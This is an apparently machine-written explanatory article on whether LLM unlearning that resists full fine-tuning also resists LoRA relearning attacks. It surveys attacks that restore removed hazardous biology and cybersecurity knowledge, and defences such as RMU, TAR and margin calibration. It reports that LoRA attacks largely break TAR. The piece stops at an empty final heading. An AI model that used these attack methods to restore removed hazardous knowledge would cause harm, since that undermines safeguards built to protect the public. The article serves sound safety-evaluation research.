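# Whether unlearning that resists full fine-tuning also resists LoRA fine-tuning

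## Unlearned models and the two ways of fine-tuning them

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Large language models train on trillions of words, and some of that text is private, copyrighted or dangerous. The knowledge is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can simply find it there and delete it. Unlearning methods instead change the weights until the model no longer shows the knowledge, and the result is called an unlearned model.

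The gold standard for unlearning, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), is a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained from scratch on the same data minus the unwanted part. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs far too much, so practical methods only approximate this standard.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define ideal unlearning for single facts. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the final weights should look the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the correct answer, and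 I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Measuring this directly is infeasible in a model with billions of weights, so researchers instead attack the model and check whether they can recover the removed information.

### Methods and tests

Every unlearning run needs two collections of data. The forget set holds the data whose influence is to go, and the retain set holds the data on which performance should stay as it was. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the task as one minimisation:

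ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets. The term ℓ_f shrinks as the model forgets, ℓ_r grows as the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of ℓ_r relative to ℓ_f. Methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f, and three of them come up often.

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make the forget set less likely under the model, the opposite of what training does. It has no natural stopping point and often severely damages the model. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that it takes a new path through the weights rather than retracing training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

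Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as rejected answers. Its gradient shrinks as the model's probability for those answers falls below the original model's, which makes NPO gentler than gradient ascent.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. RMU pushes these activations towards a random vector on forget-set text and keeps them near their original values on retain-set text.

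Researchers mostly use benchmarks to test whether unlearning worked. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Łucki and colleagues use its 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. TOFU tests whether a model can unlearn facts about fictitious authors. Researchers first fine-tune the model (train it further) on questions and answers about these authors, then try to make it forget some of them. One standard forget set has 200 question-and-answer pairs covering 10 authors.

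WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from bulk text, whereas TOFU tests knowledge that researchers added afterward. This difference matters for any claim of robustness because Deeb and Roger found that knowledge added late is easier to remove. With randomly generated birthdays, a data set similar to TOFU, their attack recovered less than 35% of the accuracy after two of three unlearning methods, though it still recovered most of it after RMU. They tried only one such data set, so the finding is a reason for caution about TOFU-style results but doesn't establish a general rule.

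### The relearning attack

A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to test whether the removed knowledge comes back. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The tester measures how well the original model and the unlearned model answer questions about the removed knowledge.
2. The tester assembles a relearn set. This may be a portion of the forget set, related public text or something unrelated, but it should not contain the answers to the test questions.
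3. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on the relearn set with the ordinary training objective, predicting the next word.
4. The tester asks the questions again. The score is the post-attack forget accuracy, and a lower score means a stronger defence.
5. As a control, the tester runs the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge.

Much of the evidence depends on the control, because any model can learn a fact from a text that states it, and a high score after such training can't show what unlearning left behind. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, ran this check on TOFU. They withheld certain book titles from the relearn set and trained a small model on that set alone, and it never produced any of the withheld titles. A model that had learned and then unlearned the titles produced them in up to 40% of cases after the same kind of training, so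 they must have come from its weights.

Such an attack does not require much access. Hu and colleagues point out that anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and that some companies sell fine-tuning of models whose weights stay private.

Three papers from 2024 showed how quickly unlearned models recover. In one of them, Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn WMDP knowledge, then fine-tuned it on public text that did not contain the answers. A second language model graded its replies from 1 to 10. The average grade rose from 1.27 after unlearning to 6.2 after fine-tuning, close to the original model's level.

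Łucki and colleagues needed even less data. RMU had lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set, which by construction doesn't overlap with the forget set, raised it to 61.6%. The same ten examples raised an NPO model's score from 29.5% to 52.7%. General ability, measured by the broad knowledge test MMLU, fell by less than two percentage points. With a thousand retain-set examples, every method they tested lost its effect completely.

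Deeb and Roger designed their attack so that fine-tuning could not reteach the facts being tested. They chose facts where knowing some does not help in guessing the others, and split them into a set T for the attacker and a set V for the test. They unlearned both sets, fine-tuned on T alone and measured accuracy on V. They then divided this accuracy by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge, the ratio was at least 88% for every method they tried that largely preserved the model's other abilities. Even when they strengthened RMU on one data set until retain accuracy fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered much of the forgotten material.

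These results suggest that the unlearning methods suppressed the knowledge, leaving it in the weights but making it hard to access. Later work has kept finding the same weakness in the standard methods. For example, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text only loosely related to the forget set can restore the knowledge, and attributes this more to shared sentence structure than to shared topic.

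Newer defences resist relearning better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's attack to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which their original model scored 57.6%. The attack raised an RMU model's score from 28.7% to 54.6%. Their best new method steers the unlearning away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. With this method, the score rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% under attack, and MMLU performance barely dropped. This large improvement makes the details of the attack, including how the attacker updates the weights, more important than they were when ten examples could break every defence.

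### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning, the simplest way to fine-tune a model, lets every weight change. Training starts from the existing weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them in the direction that makes the new data more likely. This takes a lot of memory, largely because the usual optimiser, Adam, stores two running averages for every weight it trains, on top of the weight itself. It also produces a complete new copy of the model.

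Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, a paper from Microsoft, introduced the cheaper alternative that now competes with it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A language model consists mostly of large matrices, and for each one that LoRA adapts, the formula is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen d × k matrix, which in a relearning attack belongs to the unlearned model. The attacked model uses W in place of W₀. Training changes only A, which is r × k, and B, which is d × r. Their product BA is d × k, so it can be added to W₀.

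The number r is the rank. If the input is a list of 4,096 numbers, A compresses it to r numbers and B expands those back to full length. With r = 16, everything the fine-tuning adds at this matrix passes through 16 numbers, so the update can change the matrix in at most 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning could use all 4,096.

The constant α scales the addition, and dividing it by the rank r reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. With Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, the size of each training step.

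B starts at zero and A starts at random values. The product BA is therefore zero, so the attack begins from exactly the unlearned model. A cannot also start at zero, because both matrices would then have zero gradients and training would never change them.

The saving is easy to work out. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count of trained numbers for one matrix as the rank times the sum of its two dimensions. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, LoRA trains

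16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers,

while full fine-tuning trains

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216.

LoRA's share is 0.78%. The share for the whole model can be even smaller, because users often adapt only some of the matrices. The original LoRA experiments adapted only matrices in the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and left out the feed-forward layers, which make up a good part of each block of the network.

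Hu, Shen and colleagues report that LoRA cut the memory needed to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and sped up training by about a quarter. At rank 4, with two kinds of attention matrix adapted, the file stored for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can also merge the finished addition into the weights by computing W once and storing it, which gives an ordinary model that runs at the ordinary speed. On the tasks in that paper, LoRA matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning.

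LoRA has spread widely, and *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge et al., 2024) describes exponential growth in the literature on it. Someone who downloads an unlearned model and wants to adapt it, whether with good or bad intentions, therefore has good reason to try LoRA first.

LoRA can express roughly whatever full fine-tuning can if a user applies it to every matrix, trains the few remaining parameters too, and raises the rank to its maximum. At the ranks people choose in practice, LoRA is far more restricted.

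### What "robust" leaves out

A claim that an unlearned model is robust to relearning is incomplete without the attack family, attack budget and measure used to test it.

An attack family includes all attacks that update the weights in the same way, whatever their data, learning rate or length. Full fine-tuning is one family and LoRA is another. The early papers help little in comparing them. Hu, Fu and colleagues used both, but on different tests, with full fine-tuning in their main WMDP attacks and rank-8 LoRA on TOFU. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA. Deeb and Roger's table of attack settings lists the learning rates, the number of passes over the data and the optimiser, but not the attack family.

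The attack budget is the amount of data, training steps and compute an attacker may use, and the number of configurations they may try. Deeb and Roger allowed six learning rates and six passes over the data, checked the accuracy after each pass and reported the best result. Such a search, or sweep, is necessary because a longer attack is not always stronger. In the TOFU experiments of Hu, Fu and colleagues, recovery peaked at around 30 training steps and dropped after 40, as the model began to repeat the relearn set. A tester who measured recovery only at the end of a long run would have attributed some of that drop to the defence.

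Which unlearning method is more robust also depends on the data the attacker has for fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found that methods such as NPO hold up better when the attacker fine-tunes on part of the forget set, while methods such as RMU hold up better under fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

Hu, Fu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences about the same material. The same attack on the same model therefore counts as a success or a failure depending on the test.

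Suppose a developer tests an unlearned model with a sweep of full fine-tuning attacks on a generous budget, and post-attack forget accuracy stays close to 25%. The developer releases the weights, and the first person to download them runs LoRA because full fine-tuning doesn't fit on their machine. The question of carry-over is whether resistance to one attack family protects against the other. Some researchers would expect it to, since full fine-tuning can make any change that LoRA can. Others treat LoRA as a separate attack that a defence can miss, and a third group attributes any difference to the settings of the two attacks.

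## First view: resistance to full fine-tuning covers LoRA

The case for carry-over needs only the LoRA formula, and it runs in four steps.

1. Merging a finished LoRA update into W₀ gives an ordinary weight matrix, as Hu and colleagues note in the original LoRA paper.
2. This matrix has the same shape as W₀, so full fine-tuning could in principle end at exactly the same one.
3. Full fine-tuning therefore has at least as many possible outcomes as LoRA.
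4. If no outcome of full fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, no outcome of LoRA does either.

In symbols, let S_r be the set of models that LoRA can produce at rank r, S_full the set that full fine-tuning can produce, and a(θ) the forget accuracy of a model with weights θ. Then

S_8 ⊂ S_32 ⊂ S_full,

and so

max a over S_8 ≤ max a over S_32 ≤ max a over S_full.

The best possible LoRA attack can at most equal the best possible full attack. This holds for any data set and any unlearning method.

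LoRA may be less restrictive than the formula for a single matrix suggests. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) proved that if each of L layers in a purely linear network gets an update of rank R, the updates together can correct an error of rank up to R × L. For example, 32 layers at rank 16 could correct an error of rank up to 512. For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the paper showed that a rank of half the embedding size (how many numbers represent each word) is enough to turn one model into any other of the same size, under mild conditions. With an embedding size of 4,096, that rank is 2,048, far above the ranks of 8 to 64 in the experiments below.

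Zeng and Lee consider only which updates exist, not whether training would find them. The containment argument has the same limitation, which weakens it.

### Weights that exist and weights that a run finds

Step 4 assumes that no outcome of full fine-tuning restores the knowledge. Taken literally, this is false of every unlearned model, because the original model still has the knowledge and its weights have the same shape, so a full update could restore them. A defender can only hope that no weights near the unlearned model restore the knowledge, where "near" means within the distance an attacker can move the weights. If that is true, every LoRA attack that stays within the same distance also fails. The distance must be measured on the merged matrix, because a low-rank update can still be large.

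Directly checking that no weights in a region restore the knowledge would mean testing every point in a space with billions of dimensions. Testers usually have much weaker evidence, namely that a full fine-tuning run did not reach weights that restore it. This does not show that the unlearning resists LoRA, because a LoRA run may end at weights that the full run could have reached but didn't.

A fine-tuning attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares unlearning methods on TOFU and repeats one relearning attack with different optimisers. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the attack recovered nothing from any of the models. The paper rightly concludes that this setting doesn't test robustness.

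A single attack can still help rank defences. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies one LoRA attack with fixed settings to every unlearned model and claims only to rank them, on the grounds that a stronger attack would recover more from each.

The first view is useful in practice only if "withstands full fine-tuning" means that the model survived a serious search over attack configurations. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a search, although it studies whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not unlearning. For each pair of model and attack, it tries 40 configurations and keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most 10%. It treats full fine-tuning and LoRA as separate attacks, each with its own search. Someone who completely trusted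 the containment argument could skip the LoRA search.

### An example with two weights

A toy problem shows how an attack with more options can do worse. Take a model with only two weights, x and y, and let the attacker minimise the loss

(x − 1)²/2 + 50y²,

starting from (0, 0.01). Here x = 1 means that the knowledge is back, and a large y means that the model is broken. The loss curves gently in x, with a second derivative of 1, and steeply in y, with a second derivative of 100.

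Each step of gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size η from each weight. The slope in x is x − 1, so each step multiplies the error in x by 1 − η. The slope in y is 100y, so each step multiplies y by 1 − 100η.

Suppose the attacker trains x alone with a step size of 0.5. The error halves at every step, so after 7 steps it is 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.0078, and the attacker has recovered the knowledge.

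If the attacker trains both weights at the same step size, each step multiplies y by −49, so y is about 24 after two steps and about −6.8 billion after seven. The error in x still shrinks, because the two weights of this toy model don't affect each other, but the loss diverges. In a real network, where weights interact, a divergence like this would make the model unusable.

The attacker needs a step size below 0.02 for y to converge. At 0.01, y drops to zero in one step, but the error in x shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 483 steps to reach 0.0078. Even at 0.0199, it takes 242. With a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 100 steps, the attacker would stop at x = 0.63. A tester who tried only these full fine-tuning attacks within that budget would find no complete recovery. Yet training x alone succeeds in seven steps, and full fine-tuning could have reached every point along that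 path.

The limit of 0.02 follows from a general rule that, on a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges along any direction whose curvature exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with a similar pair of directions, with curvatures of 20 and 1, where gradient descent converges at a step size of 0.09 and diverges at 0.11.

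When Cohen and colleagues trained real networks with gradient descent, the largest curvature typically rose to 2/η and hovered there, while the loss fluctuated over short stretches but kept falling over long ones. Smaller steps slowed training, though much less than in the toy problem. In one experiment, a step size small enough to keep the curvature below the limit throughout needed 3,700 iterations, against 1,000 for a larger one. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) also notes that large-scale deep learning often exceeds the limit without becoming unstable. The toy problem's ratio of 483 steps to 7 is therefore not an estimate for language models. It only proves that a less restricted search can do worse than a restricted one, even when every solution open to the restricted search is also open to it.

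It is also rather unfair to full fine-tuning, since the attacker can use a different step size for each weight. With step sizes of 0.5 for x and 0.01 for y, y reaches zero in one step and the error in x falls to 0.0078 in seven, which eliminates the gap. Adam does something similar, because it scales each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients. This is only a partial fix, because the steep directions of a real loss are generally combinations of many weights, while Adam adjusts weights one at a time.

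The example also assumes that the restricted attack leaves out exactly the steep direction. LoRA might not, because it limits the rank of the update and a steep direction can have low rank. Suppose the restriction instead ties the two weights together, so that y rises by 0.2 whenever x rises by 1. Along that line the curvature is 1 + 100 × 0.2² = 5, and the restricted attack diverges at a step size of 0.5. With smaller steps it settles at x = 0.16, while training both weights independently would eventually reach recovery at x = 1, so full fine-tuning is the stronger attack in this case, consistent with the first view.

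The toy problem doesn't show which of these restrictions real LoRA attacks resemble, and the comparison is harder still because LoRA's gradient passes through A and B. Xiao and colleagues offer some evidence that the two kinds of attack work on the same parts of a model. They had used full fine-tuning to study where relearning reverses unlearning, and then repeated the analysis with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 for four unlearning losses. In every case, most of the change during unlearning was in the directions in which the model's activations vary most, and those directions also recovered the most under attack. This fits the first view, but the analysis covers the pattern of recovery inside the model and doesn't show which attack restores more knowledge.

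### Margin calibration: a bound for both attacks

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) quantify the containment argument in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. They use the margin of the correct answer, which is the log-probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) minus the log-probability it gives to the most probable wrong token. They measure the unlearned model's average margin on the forget set and subtract the same average for a reference model trained only on the retain set. If the difference, Δ, is positive, the unlearned model still favours the correct answers more than the reference model does.

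Δ was positive in 41 of the 42 combinations of unlearning method and model size they tried. They attribute this to the balance between the two parts of the training loss. With many methods, the push to forget an answer fades once the answer has become improbable, while training on the retain set keeps its probability up. Their remedy, margin calibration, trains the unlearned model a little further with an added loss whose push doesn't fade in this way, so Δ can become negative. Another added term keeps the model's behaviour on unrelated instructions close to the reference model's.

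Their theorem then limits what an attacker can undo. Consider every attack that takes N steps, changes the weights by a distance of at most ηH per step and stays within a fixed bounded region. For all of them,

Δ_after ≤ Δ_before + ηNGH + ½Lη²NH² + c.

G is the fastest rate at which the margin can rise anywhere in the region, L limits how quickly that rate can change, and c is a small constant, below 0.1 in their setting, that comes from smoothing the margin. Limiting how far an attacker can travel therefore limits how much they can raise the margin, so if Δ is negative enough before the attack, it stays negative afterward.

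The bound depends on how far the weights move, not on which weights move, so it covers any attack within a given distance, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and attacks that exploit knowledge of the defence. A guarantee that holds for the step lengths of full fine-tuning would therefore also hold for any LoRA attack that stays in the same region and takes the same number of steps, each no longer.

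The bound is too loose to give such a guarantee in practice. Yin and colleagues measured its terms during rank-8 LoRA attacks on three calibrated models. The margin rose by 102.0, 7.2 and 1.0, while the bound allowed rises of 12,641, 335 and 53. Calibration had brought Δ to only −91, −4.0 and +1.8, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The first two measured rises exceed the depth that calibration had gained, though this comparison is rough because the rises and depths were measured on different samples. Yin and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't rank the attack families, since only experiments can show whether full fine-tuning takes longer steps than LoRA.

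### Margin calibration: the experiments

The practical evidence comes from attacks on TOFU, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on a few examples from the forget set and the model is then tested on the rest. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1, so a lower score means a stronger defence. When attackers used twenty examples and rank-8 LoRA, calibration lowered the average score across 14 unlearning methods from 0.41 to 0.18 on a model with about a billion parameters. Attackers who knew about the defence and trained directly to raise the margin did no better, scoring 0.15.

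Yin and colleagues also tried other attacks on five of the methods. The table gives the average score after each attack. The averages for full fine-tuning with twenty examples are calculated from their results for the individual methods.

| Attack | Forget-set examples | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20 | 0.439 | 0.184 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 20 | 0.406 | 0.257 |
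| Full fine-tuning | 20 | 0.432 | 0.165 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50 | 0.442 | 0.182 |
| Soft prompt, 100 vectors | – | 0.260 | 0.072 |

A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors placed in front of the question. It doesn't change the weights, so neither the theorem nor the containment argument applies to it. It was also a weak test for two of the five models, recovering less than 0.04 from them even without calibration.

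Calibration helped against every attack in the table. Across the whole study, it lowered recovery in all 97 comparisons under rank-8 LoRA and all 46 under full fine-tuning. In this sense, its benefit carries over between the two kinds of fine-tuning.

Some of the benefit may come from damage to the model, however, because a damaged model has more to relearn before it can answer anything. On the small model, calibration cut the average score for retained abilities from 0.27 to 0.11, and three of the 14 calibrated models fell close to guessing on MMLU. At eight billion parameters, calibration lowered MMLU scores by at most three percentage points for 11 of 14 methods, and it still reduced recovery under both families of attack for all 13 methods attacked at that size.

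Yin and colleagues call full fine-tuning with 50 examples "the worst case in our budget envelope", partly because it removes the rank limit. This reasoning applies the first view, but their experiment can't support it because it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the rank limit. The run also increased the number of examples from 20 to 50, which increased the number of training steps.

At equal budgets, the order reverses. With twenty examples, the 14 calibrated models averaged 0.179 under rank-8 LoRA and 0.128 under full fine-tuning. LoRA recovered more than full fine-tuning from ten of them, the same amount from one, and at most 0.002 less from the other three. With fifty examples, the results are more mixed. The calibrated NPO model reached 0.295 under rank-8 LoRA and 0.268 under full fine-tuning, while a model unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, reached 0.023 under LoRA and 0.044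 under full fine-tuning.

The results at rank 32 are even stronger evidence against using full fine-tuning as the only test. With twenty examples, raising the rank limit from 8 to 32 and then removing it only gives the attacker more options, yet average recovery across the five calibrated models rises from 0.184 to 0.257 and then falls to 0.165. Most of this change comes from the SimNPO model, which scores 0.025, 0.272 and 0.026. A tester who used only full fine-tuning, or only LoRA at rank 8, would have judged this model almost completely resistant.

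These results are consistent with the containment argument, because full fine-tuning could have reached the same weights as the rank-32 attack, even though it didn't. The paper doesn't give the learning rates of its attacks, so the full fine-tuning runs may have used an unsuitable one.

Calibration is a clear example of weights that exist but that an attack may never find. It is a rank-32 LoRA update merged into the model. Subtracting it is also a rank-32 update, so in principle an attacker could cancel the calibration exactly, either with full fine-tuning or with LoRA of that rank on the same matrices. This would restore the uncalibrated model, from which rank-8 LoRA training on twenty examples recovers, on average, more than twice as much as from the calibrated one. The calibrated models' resistance therefore depends on training not finding the update that cancels calibration, and the failure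 of a full fine-tuning run to find it doesn't show that LoRA training will fail too.

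## Second view: LoRA is a separate attack that a defence can miss

Yin and colleagues calibrated their models without simulating any attacks. Other developers simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them, but such a defence may work only against attacks that resemble the simulated ones. This is another reason why resistance to full fine-tuning may not carry over to LoRA. On the second view, the two methods differ enough that a defence can withstand one and fail against the other.

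The main evidence concerns a defence called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published. TAR is meant to remove hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity so thoroughly that an attacker could not restore it with a reasonable amount of computing, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. It is not meant to stop attackers who could afford a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train a model of their own.

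### How TAR trains a model to resist attacks

TAR first applies ordinary unlearning with a method similar to RMU, but with a separate random vector for each token. This step alone lowers accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning attacks bring it back to 61.6% on average, so this step, like RMU, is vulnerable to fine-tuning.

The developer then trains the model against simulated attacks, repeating these steps 750 times.

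1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along the way, for example after every fourth step, measure how uncertain the copy's predictions are on forget-set text that the attack did not use.
3. At each of these points, compute which change in the weights would make the predictions more uncertain.
4. Apply these changes to the model itself, along with others that preserve its performance on the retain set, and discard the copy.

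In symbols, the developer minimises

λ_TR · E[ℓ_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_r · ℓ_r(θ).

attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks in training. The formula resembles the general one for unlearning, except that the forgetting term applies to the model after an attack. The retain loss ℓ_r combines the usual next-word loss on retain-set text with a penalty for activations that drift from those of a reference copy. For biology, λ_TR was 4 and λ_r was 1.

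The loss ℓ_TR is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its predictions. If the model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With four possible tokens, a confident prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. An even spread of 0.25 each has the maximum entropy, log 4 ≈ 1.39. Llama 3 chooses among roughly 128,000 tokens, so its maximum is about 11.8. At that maximum, the correct token gets a probability of 1 in 128,000, and the attacker has recovered nothing.

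Tamirisa and colleagues also tried the more obvious option, maximising the attacker's own loss. This made the loss explode in the first few steps of an attack but left it low at later steps, so an attacker only had to keep fine-tuning. When they maximised entropy instead, the loss eventually stayed high for all 64 simulated steps.

Step 3 needs a shortcut, because an exact calculation would have to trace how each weight affects 64 further steps of training. TAR writes the attacked weights as θ + Δ and treats Δ, the change that the attack made, as a constant. Adding a constant doesn't affect a derivative, so TAR can use the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at the original ones. Nothing in the method restricts it to full fine-tuning, and the same shortcut would work for a simulated LoRA attack, where Δ is the merged update (α/r)BA.

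Nearly all of TAR's resistance to fine-tuning comes from the simulated attacks, so the choice of attacks to simulate matters a lot. The initial safeguard makes the released model score low. Without the safeguard, a model trained with simulated attacks scored 47.3% on the biology questions before any attack and 35.5% afterwards. With it, the model scored 28.1% before and 35.2% afterwards.

### Only full fine-tuning in training

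Training for the biology model used six full fine-tuning attacks of 64 steps each, which combined three choices of data with two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. Training for the chemistry and cybersecurity models also used six attacks each, all full fine-tuning.

The biology model was tested against 26 attacks of 500 steps each, nearly eight times the length of the simulated ones. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and some used text absent from training. Twenty-four were full fine-tuning, and the other two were LoRA at rank 16, applied to all the attention and feed-forward matrices.

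The two LoRA attacks used forget-set text and the same two learning rates as the simulated attacks. Each matches one of the full fine-tuning attacks in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Their settings were therefore fairly close to those TAR had trained against, apart from the attack family and the length.

The table gives the published results for biology, averaged over all 26 attacks. Retain accuracy comes from MMLU questions on other subjects.

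| Model | Retain accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy before attack | Post-attack forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept average accuracy after attack within about ten points of guessing. For chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR's averages after attack were 27.1% and 28.6%, but attackers had less to recover in these subjects because the undefended model scored only 47.8% and 46.4%. But TAR also lowered retain accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three subjects.

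The averages show that the resistance lasted well beyond the 64 steps of training. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. In the same attack on a model unlearned with another method, LLMU, the loss took fewer than 20 steps to fall to the range where the knowledge returns. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the long attack with the training data in different orders, the resistance was consistent for 500 steps and varied after that.

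TAR's resistance extended less reliably to LoRA. The TAR paper acknowledges "varying robustness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the group of methods that includes LoRA, and to some learning rates that training had not covered. It attributes both weaknesses to TAR's sensitivity to the attacks simulated in training.

They report the results of individual attacks in a colour-coded chart and give no separate figure for LoRA in the text. The published average doesn't show how well LoRA worked, because it could be this low even if LoRA had worked perfectly. If both LoRA attacks had restored the full 70.5%, the other 24 attacks would only have needed to average 32.3% to produce the overall 35.2%.

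Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. In that setting, all three simulated attacks and all five test attacks were full fine-tuning, so the results provide no evidence about LoRA.

### The same attack with LoRA in place of full fine-tuning

A second group, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), independently tested TAR's public biology model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using several attack configurations from the original study. Two of these differ only in that one updates every weight and the other uses LoRA. Both train on forget-set text for 1,000 steps with the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵).

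The full attack had raised the model's score to about 45% in the original study, a partial recovery. Qi and colleagues report that the LoRA attack "largely breaks the TAR safeguard", and add that the original study had already reported this without emphasising it in its security claims. They obtained the result both with TAR's own code and with their own program, built around a standard training library. In the first version of their paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) wrote more bluntly that LoRA bypasses TAR's protections. Both versions show the accuracy after the LoRA attack only in a chart, so the text does not quantify "largely".

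The LoRA attack didn't use more compute than the corresponding full fine-tuning attack. Qi and colleagues estimate that it took 7.1 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about a fifth fewer than the 8.9 × 10¹⁷ for full fine-tuning, though they consider these estimates accurate only to the order of magnitude.

This comparison is rare because only the attack family changes and the knowledge comes from pretraining. A developer who had tested TAR with full fine-tuning alone would have underestimated what an attacker could do with LoRA. Qi and colleagues argue that the result could count as a security failure wherever an attacker might use LoRA, which is surely the case for a model with public weights.

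The comparison still doesn't show that TAR resists full fine-tuning but fails against LoRA. Full fine-tuning with the same configuration exceeded 60% in the best of five repeated runs, so part of LoRA's advantage may be that it succeeds more reliably. The attacks also ran for 1,000 steps, twice as many as in TAR's revised results and well past the point where TAR's resistance to full fine-tuning becomes variable. The gap might be larger or smaller on shorter runs.

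Both LoRA attacks also trained on forget-set text, and neither study reports a control on a model that never had the knowledge. This weakens any claim about what TAR left in the weights, but it matters less for comparing the attack families because they used the same training data.

### Why LoRA might get past TAR

TAR measures its entropy loss at points along the paths of simulated attacks. If those attacks use full fine-tuning, every weight can change along these paths. A LoRA attack starts from the same weights but moves in a different direction, because it can change each matrix only by a low-rank product. After a few steps, it may reach weights where TAR never measured the entropy loss. TAR can still help there, because a change that makes one path difficult often affects nearby weights too, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

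The first view's containment argument doesn't help, because it requires a defence that works throughout a region of weights, and simulated attacks sample only a few paths through that region.

When TAR kept forget accuracy low after an attack, Tamirisa and colleagues found that retain accuracy was low too. Many of the failed attacks therefore damaged the model in general, rather than leaving it competent but without one kind of knowledge. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but it also means that honest users must keep forget-set material out of their own training data.

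This suggests that TAR may work partly by making fine-tuning destructive. If so, its resistance might not carry over to an attack that disturbs the model less. Such an attack might avoid the damage and recover the knowledge, much as the restricted search in the toy problem avoided the steep direction. One small experiment shows that some fine-tuning is harmless. Training the biology model on economics text at a low learning rate raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its forget accuracy only moved from 28.1% to 30.1%. Since the experiment didn't use biology text, it doesn't show what a gentle attack with such text would recover.

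One objection to this view is that LoRA may not be a special case. TAR mostly withstood many kinds of attack that its training had left out, including other optimisers, new data and much longer attacks. The study reports two weaknesses, LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates. If a change of learning rate within full fine-tuning can also defeat TAR, then the attacks it resists and the attacks it misses don't divide neatly into full fine-tuning and LoRA.

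### Can developers patch the gap?

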